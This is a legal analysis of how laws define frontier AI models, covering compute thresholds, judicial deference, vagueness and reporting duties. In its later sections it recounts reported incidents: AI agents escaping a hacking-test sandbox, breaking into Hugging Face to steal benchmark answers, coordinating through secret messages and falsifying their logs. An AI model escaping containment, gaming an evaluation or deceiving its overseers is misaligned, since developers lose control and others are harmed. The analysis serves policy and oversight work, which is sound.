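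The middle wording resembles California's SB 1047 as the state Senate passed it in May 2024. A company that had trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations would argue that Congress told the agency to consider how well each model was likely to perform, and that a blanket threshold also covers badly trained models. The agency would answer that nobody can apply a test of expected performance before training without translating it into an amount of compute. Under Chevron, a court would probably have upheld the threshold on that basis.

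The agency's best strategy now would be to present the threshold as a finding of fact. Loper Bright concerns what statutes mean, and judges still defer considerably to an agency's factual findings. If the agency had good evidence that a typical developer could now match a 2024 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it would be asking the judge to trust its evidence about algorithms rather than its interpretation of the statute. The company could still object that the statute requires the agency to prove its case for each model separately. The agency might avoid that objection by publishing the threshold as guidance and proving expected performance whenever a company disputed it, but this would be slower.

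An express power has limits too. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let officials only raise its thresholds, so a court could easily strike down a reduction below the statutory figures. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* adds that agencies may regulate more cautiously because they can no longer count on courts to defer to them.

### Major questions

Even an agency with a plausible reading of its statute can lose in court if it claims too much power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down an EPA plan to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, partly by shifting generation away from coal. The justices held that an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. Under this "major questions doctrine," the statute remains valid, but judges read it more narrowly than they otherwise might.

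*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical federal licensing law that directs the Commerce Department to define frontier models by "technical conditions" and keep the definition up to date. After the department has used a compute threshold for ten years, developers find a way to train very capable systems cheaply, and the department adds a capability test to cover them. A sceptical judge might find that Congress had not clearly authorised the department to require licences in a large new part of the economy under a less objective test.

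The department would have a good answer, since measured capability is arguably a technical condition and "update" implies that the conditions will change. Justice Kagan similarly argued in her West Virginia dissent that Congress had used broad language because it expected technology to change. But the strength of the department's position would depend heavily on the definition's legal consequences. A new reporting duty for thirty companies is hard to portray as a question of great national significance, but a power to keep their products off the market is much easier to portray that way, even if the definition is identical.

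The Supreme Court returned to the major questions doctrine on February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The President had imposed tariffs on most of the country's trading partners under a 1977 emergency law that lets him "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the law does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only two colleagues joined him in doing so. Kagan and two others found the ordinary meaning of the statute sufficient. The three dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

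The split leaves some doubt about how far the doctrine applies when officials cite national security, as they probably would in a dispute over frontier AI. Still, basing a licensing system for domestic AI models on a general verb in an older law would be legally risky, because justices with different methods agreed that the verb in this case was not enough. Export controls have a stronger legal basis, since the 2018 act expressly lets the Commerce Department control technology.

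### How much power Congress can give away

The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving its legislative power to an agency, but Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has accepted an instruction to set prices that are "generally fair and equitable", and it has struck down statutes on nondelegation grounds in only two cases, both in 1935.

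For several years the test looked as if it might become stricter. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court upheld a statute that let the Attorney General decide how its registration rules applied to people who had committed sex offences before it passed. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, would have required Congress to make "all the relevant policy decisions" itself and leave agencies only to fill in details. If a majority had adopted his view, a statute that only told an agency to define "frontier model" could have been struck down, because the definition determines which companies have duties.

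The Court declined to impose a stricter limit on delegation in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in June 2025. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service in rural areas, schools and poorer households, and the Federal Communications Commission sets their contributions. The challengers argued that Congress had to fix a rate or a maximum. The Court ruled six to three, with Gorsuch again dissenting, that Congress had given enough guidance by telling the commission to collect what was "sufficient" for purposes described in the statute.

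This supports letting an agency define frontier AI. If a statute told the agency to set its threshold where it best covers models that could cause mass casualties, and to consider the cost to smaller firms, it would offer at least as much guidance as the word "sufficient". Congress would not have to supply a figure, but it should probably do more than give the agency the power to set one. The Court has said that Congress need give no direction on minor terms, such as which "country elevators" are exempt from rules on grain storage, but must give substantial guidance on air standards that affect the whole economy. A definition of frontier AI would therefore need more guidance if it triggered a licence requirement, which is closer to the air standards, than if it triggered only a short report, which is closer to the grain elevator exemption.

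### The rule against vague laws

Courts can also strike down a law because it is too vague. The Constitution's due process guarantees require a law to give people fair notice of what it forbids and to be precise enough to prevent officials and juries from enforcing it arbitrarily. This rule applies to definitions written by legislatures as well as those written by agencies.

Judges decide how much vagueness to tolerate based on the consequences, and they apply the strictest test to criminal penalties and laws that restrict speech. They are more forgiving of civil rules for businesses, which can consult lawyers or ask the regulator what it expects. A law is more likely to survive a vagueness challenge if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. A company whose conduct a law clearly covers generally can't challenge the law because its wording might be unclear for someone else.

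In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California criminal law that required people stopped on the street to produce "credible and reliable" identification, because the law left each police officer to decide what that meant. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court considered a law that lengthened prison sentences for repeat offenders whose past crimes presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as burglary, and then estimate its danger. The Court held that these two steps together made the law too uncertain, but it did not doubt laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually did.

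### "No meaningful human oversight"

California's SB 53 counts certain crimes by a model as part of a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a customer's AI agent steals $1.5 billion from a payment company in one night. One of the customer's employees receives a summary every two hours but never reads past the first line. The model's developer, a very large company, decides this was meaningful oversight and does not report the theft. The Attorney General sues for a penalty, and the developer argues that the phrase is too vague to enforce.

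Its best argument is that the Act doesn't say how to measure whether oversight is "meaningful". The test could be how often a person looks, how much she understands, whether she can stop the agent, or whether she would have stopped it. These tests might give different answers for the sleepy employee, and the developer can't interview her within the 15 days it has to report. No agency can issue a binding definition, so the Attorney General can wait until an incident embarrasses a company and then choose the test that makes it liable, much as the police officer in Kolender could choose what identification to accept.

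The Attorney General would reply that courts apply words such as "reasonable" and "material" every day. The penalty is civil, and it falls only on companies with expert staff and more than $500 million in revenue. A judge would apply the phrase to what happened on one actual night, which *Johnson* allows. Some cases are also clear, such as an agent that nobody watches for eight months. A company in doubt could report the theft anyway, with little downside.

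The Attorney General should win a challenge to the phrase as a whole. The Attorney General would probably win this case too, because an employee who reads one line in two hours is supervising very little. The developer would have a better chance if the employee had read every summary without understanding it. Even then, a court might prefer to interpret "meaningful" in the developer's favour rather than strike it down.

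The phrase is more open to a vagueness challenge where the Act requires a large developer to assess the risk of future incidents. The developer must predict how strangers will supervise the model, what the model might do and how much damage would follow, which resembles the double guess in Johnson. The Act partly avoids this problem by letting each developer choose and publish its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the developer has a standard it understands. Courts could also scrutinize the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk more closely because it restricts speech, though its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps the state defend it.

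Criminal penalties would change how courts weigh unclear definitions. The FRONTIER Act would allow prison for people who wilfully disobey an order to stop a model. The wording of the order would normally give them fair notice, even if the statute is unclear. A defendant could still argue that "imminent catastrophic risk" is so vague that the Commerce Secretary can pick targets at will.

### How quickly an agency can change a definition

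An agency with clear power to revise a definition still needs time to do it. The schedule below is plausible for a significant federal rule that lowers a compute threshold. Its stages are the normal ones, but the durations are invented.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Gather evidence and draft the proposal | 4 |
| White House review of the proposal | 3 |
| Public comment | 2 |
| Answer the comments and write the final rule | 4 |
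| White House review of the final rule | 3 |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 2 |
| Total | 18 |

If frontier training compute doubles every six months, as Ansari estimates, the largest training runs would use eight times as much compute eighteen months after an agency begins its work. A sensible agency would therefore forecast where the threshold should be by then. But a forecast is easier to attack in court than a measurement, and officials who set controls on supercomputers made a serious mistake by relying on one.

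The good-cause exception to these steps applies only where they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and courts interpret it narrowly. An agency would have a strong case for acting at once and taking comments later if evaluators discovered that a model below the threshold could design a working pathogen, and the developer planned to release the weights within days. Gradual improvement in training methods would be a weak justification, because the agency could have anticipated it. If a judge rejects the agency's justification, the court can set the rule aside, so an agency that skips these steps to save a year may lose two years in court.

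Rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function are also exempt from the usual notice and comment. This exemption may cover a threshold for exports, but it would be hard to justify for a duty that applies to every domestic developer.

Congress can also exempt a rule from White House review, and the White House office can waive its own review. When an agency misses a deadline set by Congress, as often happens, a court can order it to act but usually can't dictate its decision. A statute could also let an agency adopt a formula once, such as a threshold that falls by a set percentage every year, so that later changes would need no new rule. The formula would work poorly if the forecast behind it were wrong.

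### State courts and state agencies

Loper Bright interprets a federal procedural law, so it doesn't bind state judges when they read state statutes. California's courts never fully adopted Chevron. They review lightly the rules an agency makes under delegated lawmaking power, but the weight they give an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances. New York's judges defer to agencies more readily on technical terms than on pure questions of statutory interpretation. Florida's constitution has forbidden deference to agencies' interpretations since 2018.

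New York courts also limit agencies' power to make policy. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the health board had made a choice that belonged to the city council. The office that administers the state's RAISE Act would probably face the same objection if it tried to extend the act to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

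State rulemaking also takes time. California normally gives the public 45 days to comment, and a separate state office then has 30 working days to review the rule. That office can reject a regulation for lack of clarity, so an agency's definition, unlike one in a statute, may be checked for vague wording before any company sues.

### Vagueness suits against state AI laws

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has brought two suits challenging state AI laws partly as vague. One is against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. According to Goodwin (2026), xAI complains that the law doesn't explain how much detail the summary needs. For example, the phrase doesn't make clear whether a developer can say only that it used text from public websites or must list the sites.

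*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that the Attorney General had issued no guidance, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly general summaries. Sokhansanj uses these summaries to argue against xAI's separate claim that the law takes its trade secrets. The summaries also weaken the vagueness claim, because two rivals found a way to comply, though they would be stronger evidence if the state had confirmed that they were good enough.

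In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) lists vagueness as one of the company's three claims. Its free speech claim may prove more serious. The judge thought the law probably compelled only commercial speech (quoted in Reason, 2026), but according to Lawfare he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" on the free speech claim later. xAI appealed, and the parties were still filing briefs in July, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, supported the law (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

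The other suit, which xAI filed on April 9, 2026, attacked a Colorado law against discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (Mealey's) quotes the complaint as saying that Colorado failed to "adequately define" the law's terms, and that this "invites arbitrary enforcement" because the Attorney General alone enforces the law. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) goes further, summarising the complaint as saying that the law left "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "algorithmic discrimination" undefined, for the Attorney General to settle in later rules. That can't be quite right, since xAI also objected to the content of the law's definition of "algorithmic discrimination".

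No judge decided whether xAI was right. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and on April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of both sides and the department (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Colorado then repealed the law and replaced it on May 14 with one that applies from January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The Attorney General scheduled a hearing on rules under the new law for October 26, and enforcement was still on hold that month (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). Under the court's order, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction (National Law Review, *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*, 2026). If the rules define the disputed terms clearly, they may resolve much of the vagueness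 claim before anyone argues it in court.

Neither suit concerns a frontier AI law, but a company that wanted to challenge one would need to act early. xAI also challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, this time on free-speech grounds alone. On September 4 a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

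## The definitions applied to the models and incidents of 2026

Somebody has to establish the facts these definitions depend on before a court can interpret any of them. For a compute threshold, the relevant fact is how many operations a company used to train its model. Outsiders can only estimate that number for most leading models.

### How many models pass the thresholds

The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might also be above that threshold. To compile its list, which runs to mid-2025, the group went through recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top models on benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. It counted each model once, however many variants the developer had made from it.

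Only two of the 33 models have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26). Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Eight of the 33 have no estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Epoch rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Where a developer discloses too little, the group often works backwards from benchmark scores, using models of known compute to learn what score a given amount of training usually produces. When it tried this method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, made this way, is 6.4 × 10^25. An error of that size in either direction gives:

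6.4 × 10^25 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^25

6.4 × 10^25 × 2.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26

GPT-4.5 is above the EU threshold in both cases, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the estimates whether it is a frontier model under California's SB 53. Epoch concluded that GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If the central estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 probably also fell below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations.

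The list ends too early to include any model released in 2026, so it has no estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives forecasts for later years. It projects the largest training run of each year from spending, chip prices and the length of runs, then assumes that other developers' models will be spread out below the largest much as in the past. Its median forecast, which Maldonado cites, is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 the median is 235 and the scenarios range from 61 to 528.

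*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 (90 per cent interval 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306). Steady growth between Epoch's two medians would give about 118 models above 10^26 on the same date, which is within the paper's interval. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and extend earlier trends, so they are weak evidence about how many models passed the thresholds in 2026. Both imply that a fixed threshold will soon cover dozens of models. The paper warns that a regulator who underestimates the number may hire too few people or burden too many companies.

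### Who can check a developer's figure

Regulators rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari surveys technical ways to check those reports, and the most practical is to use cloud companies' existing billing records. Suppose the records show that a developer rented 30,000 chips for 90 days, and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed the chips would have performed about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, but real training runs well below that speed. The total would be 9.3 × 10^25 at 40 per cent of full speed, so SB 53 would not apply, but 1.05 × 10^26 at 45 per cent, which would make the model a frontier model.

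So the records can expose a report that is badly wrong, but they can't settle a close case. They also miss training on a company's own machines, and no single cloud company's records cover a run that a developer divides among several. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Tamper-resistant meters built into chips would be more reliable. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

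Until then, checking depends on people with access to a company's records. The European Commission can demand information and fine a company that misleads it, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors see how a company trains its models and allocates its computing power, which could resolve the 40 or 45 per cent question.

### What a training threshold misses

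Even an accurate figure for training compute may be a poor measure of what a model can do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". He lists four ways, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a very capable model below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an already trained model, or use more computation when the model answers.

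Careful counting rules can deal with much of the first three, but no rule about training can deal with the fourth. SB 53, for example, has a counting rule that includes the original training run when a developer modifies an earlier model. In Ansari's illustration of the fourth, a model that answers in one pass might need 10^26 training operations to gain an ability that a model that makes many attempts or reasons at greater length could gain with only 10^24. The second model's training would be a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the EU's, though the Commission could still designate it.

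Epoch thinks OpenAI's reasoning model o1 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train and the small reasoning model o3-mini probably took fewer. The EU's presumption therefore probably covers o1 but not o3-mini, even though o3-mini is newer and matched o1 in mathematics and coding.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, have generally trailed the best closed models. The delay gives officials time to learn about a dangerous ability before it spreads, but it can also move the open version out of the law's reach. Suppose a closed model needs 1.5 × 10^26 operations to acquire some ability, an open model matches it a year later, and algorithms double in efficiency every 16 months, as the Reason Foundation estimates. The open model then needs:

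1.5 × 10^26 ÷ 2^(12/16) ≈ 8.9 × 10^25 operations

SB 53 covers the closed model, whose developer can still withdraw it, and not the open one, which nobody can recall.

Compute is still a useful criterion despite these gaps, though regulators shouldn't rely on it alone. Epoch still finds a correlation between training compute and benchmark performance, and developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. Ansari himself considers thresholds a useful first screen, "necessary" but "not sufficient". Regulators also need a power like the Commission's to add individual models, so that they can cover efficient models below the threshold.

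### A capability test that went wrong

After screening models by compute, the obvious next step is to test what they can do, as the June 2026 executive order does for hacking. The break-in at Hugging Face began with such a test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI wanted to measure how good several models were at hacking, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. To get an accurate result, it switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks.

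The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached one with internet access. OpenAI says they then reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. They broke in using stolen credentials and other methods, taking more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

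METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent report in late August. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) writes for Mission Local that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

This evidence is a problem for a law based on test scores. An official who saw only the score of a model that stole the answers would have overestimated its ability on the assigned tasks and missed a more alarming skill, breaking into a real company. The false logs are a further problem because evaluators often use logs to find out how a model reached its result. An official evaluation therefore needs records the model can't alter, although the false logs don't prove that a model deliberately performed badly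 to avoid regulation.

Scores also depend on the software around a model. Ansari writes that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once a developer gives it tools, a lasting memory and a program that lets it keep trying. A government might test the bare model in March and find it below the legal threshold, and a customer might then push the same model above it in April by building better software. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A legal designation, or a decision not to designate, could expire in the same way.

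The best models now often come close to a perfect score on a new benchmark within months. Suppose a law covers any model that solves 60 of 100 tasks. In the first year one model passes with 62, and in the second a dozen score between 97 and 99. If the law aims to single out the frontier, the test no longer works, because a difference of one task, perhaps a faulty one, would decide who has duties. But if solving 60 tasks indicates a dangerous ability, the law should cover all dozen models, and the test still identifies them.

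### Whether the break-in involved a "catastrophic risk"

The models' conduct in July fits the list in California's definition of catastrophic risk fairly well. They carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. OpenAI's staff had started the test, but they could hardly exercise meaningful oversight of an attack they didn't know was happening.

KQED and Mission Local report no deaths or injuries and no loss near $1 billion, so the harm was far below the level in the definition. That doesn't quite settle whether the definition applies, because it concerns risk, and a risk can exist without causing any damage.

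It matters more whether anyone could have foreseen, before the test, that these models would escape and cause a loss above the threshold in a single incident. An escape was foreseeable. In April a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system, and it succeeded and then went further than he had asked. OpenAI had also noticed irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local. It is harder to show that a billion-dollar loss was foreseeable. The agents attacked one company in search of something fairly specific, and OpenAI could argue that the chance of a disaster was too small to be "material". But models able to do this to Hugging Face might have been able to do it to a hospital network or a payment company. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and a competent assessment should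 at least have considered that possibility.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, one kind of which is harm that results from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. Suppose a company identifies a risk that escaped agents will erase $2 billion of data. Agents then escape and erase $3 million of data before engineers stop them. A regulator could argue that the risk materialised when the deletion began, so the $3 million loss must be reported. The more natural reading is that the risk never materialised, because it was a risk of losing more than $1 billion and no such loss occurred. On that reading, this part of the law does not require companies to report near misses.

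### Whether California or Congress would require a report

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, but omits California's injury requirement from two of them.

| Kind of incident | California, SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Any case | Not known to have happened |
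| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Covered | Covered | Probably not, under either |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Any case | FRONTIER Act only |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | If it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same condition | Arguably, under both |

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That is plainly right for loss of control, because the agents injured nobody, even though they escaped OpenAI's control in any ordinary sense.

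His conclusion is weaker for deception. Faking a log looks like a deceptive technique against the developer, and hiding an attack on a real company arguably shows increased catastrophic risk. METR published its findings about the logs more than two weeks after Snow spoke, though OpenAI may have told the state about them privately. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't address the logs.

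OpenAI's best defence would be the exception for evaluations. SB 53 applies this exception only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation is "designed to elicit" that behaviour, so KQED is too broad in writing that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but it could argue that running a hacking test with the filters off encourages a model to get round every kind of control, including monitoring. A court might well reject that argument, because the test did not call for the models to deceive OpenAI's own staff. The company could also say that the agents falsified their logs for some other purpose, such as getting a better score. The state would then need evidence of whom the false entries were meant to mislead.

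Under the FRONTIER Act, the loss of control alone would have required a report. The bill's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The models were out of control as soon as they left the sandbox, so OpenAI's deadline would not have depended on whether it knew about Hugging Face. The report would have been confidential, and Hugging Face would not necessarily have received a warning. California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, also exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act.

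The federal category, by contrast, is too broad, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Suppose a company tells a coding agent to edit one folder, the agent deletes a file in another, and an engineer stops it within a minute. Under a literal reading of the bill, this may be a reportable loss of control. A company facing penalties of up to $1 million a day would report such minor incidents to be safe, and officials would have to sort the serious cases from the rest.

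OpenAI's August proposal falls in between, because it depends on whether a model could get past a third party's security. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The Hugging Face attack easily fits the proposed definition. It probably doesn't cover another incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model had broken out of OpenAI's own security, but posting on a public site need not involve getting past anyone else's. A better definition would cover a model that gets past any security boundary meant to contain it, whether the developer's or somebody else's. That would include both incidents and leave out the deleted file.

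State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He is probably right. Under the bill's final text, a reportable incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, but it did not have to injure anyone. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the break-in increased the risk or only revealed an existing one.

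### The definitions side by side

The table compares the main definitions. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Covered model | Covered danger | Who decides | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Systemic risk, with no minimum harm | The provider notifies, and the Commission rules on objections and can add models | The Commission can amend the threshold and criteria, but only legislators can redefine systemic risk |
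| South Korea, AI Basic Act | System above 10^26 that uses the most advanced technology | Broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights | The company calculates its compute, and the ministry judges the rest | The government amends its decree |
| California, SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 | Catastrophic risk | The developer first, then the Attorney General and courts | The Legislature votes, with annual advice on scope only |
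| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | The developer first, then state officials and courts | The legislature votes, with annual advice from 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | The developer first, then its auditor, state officials and courts | The legislature votes |
| FRONTIER Act | Same as California | Catastrophic risk, including help with cyber weapons | The developer first, licensed verifiers for the largest companies, the Commerce Secretary in emergencies | Officials can raise the scope thresholds, and Congress must make any other change |
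| Executive Order 14409 | Model above a classified threshold | Advanced cyber capabilities | The NSA's director | Officials change the threshold without public notice |
| Export-control letters | Any controlled product that Commerce names | "Unacceptable risk" of certain military or weapons uses abroad | The Commerce Department | Commerce sends a new letter |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Any supplier's product | Supply chain risk | The Defense Secretary for military contracts, subject to review in the D.C. Circuit | Congress votes, or a court reads the words differently |

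When the developer decides first, the result depends on whether anyone can check that decision. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

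The investigation of the break-in was unusually open, but OpenAI limited its scope. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. If a rule like the one in the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the deadline for a report would have depended on what OpenAI knew and when, which the investigators had agreed not to examine.
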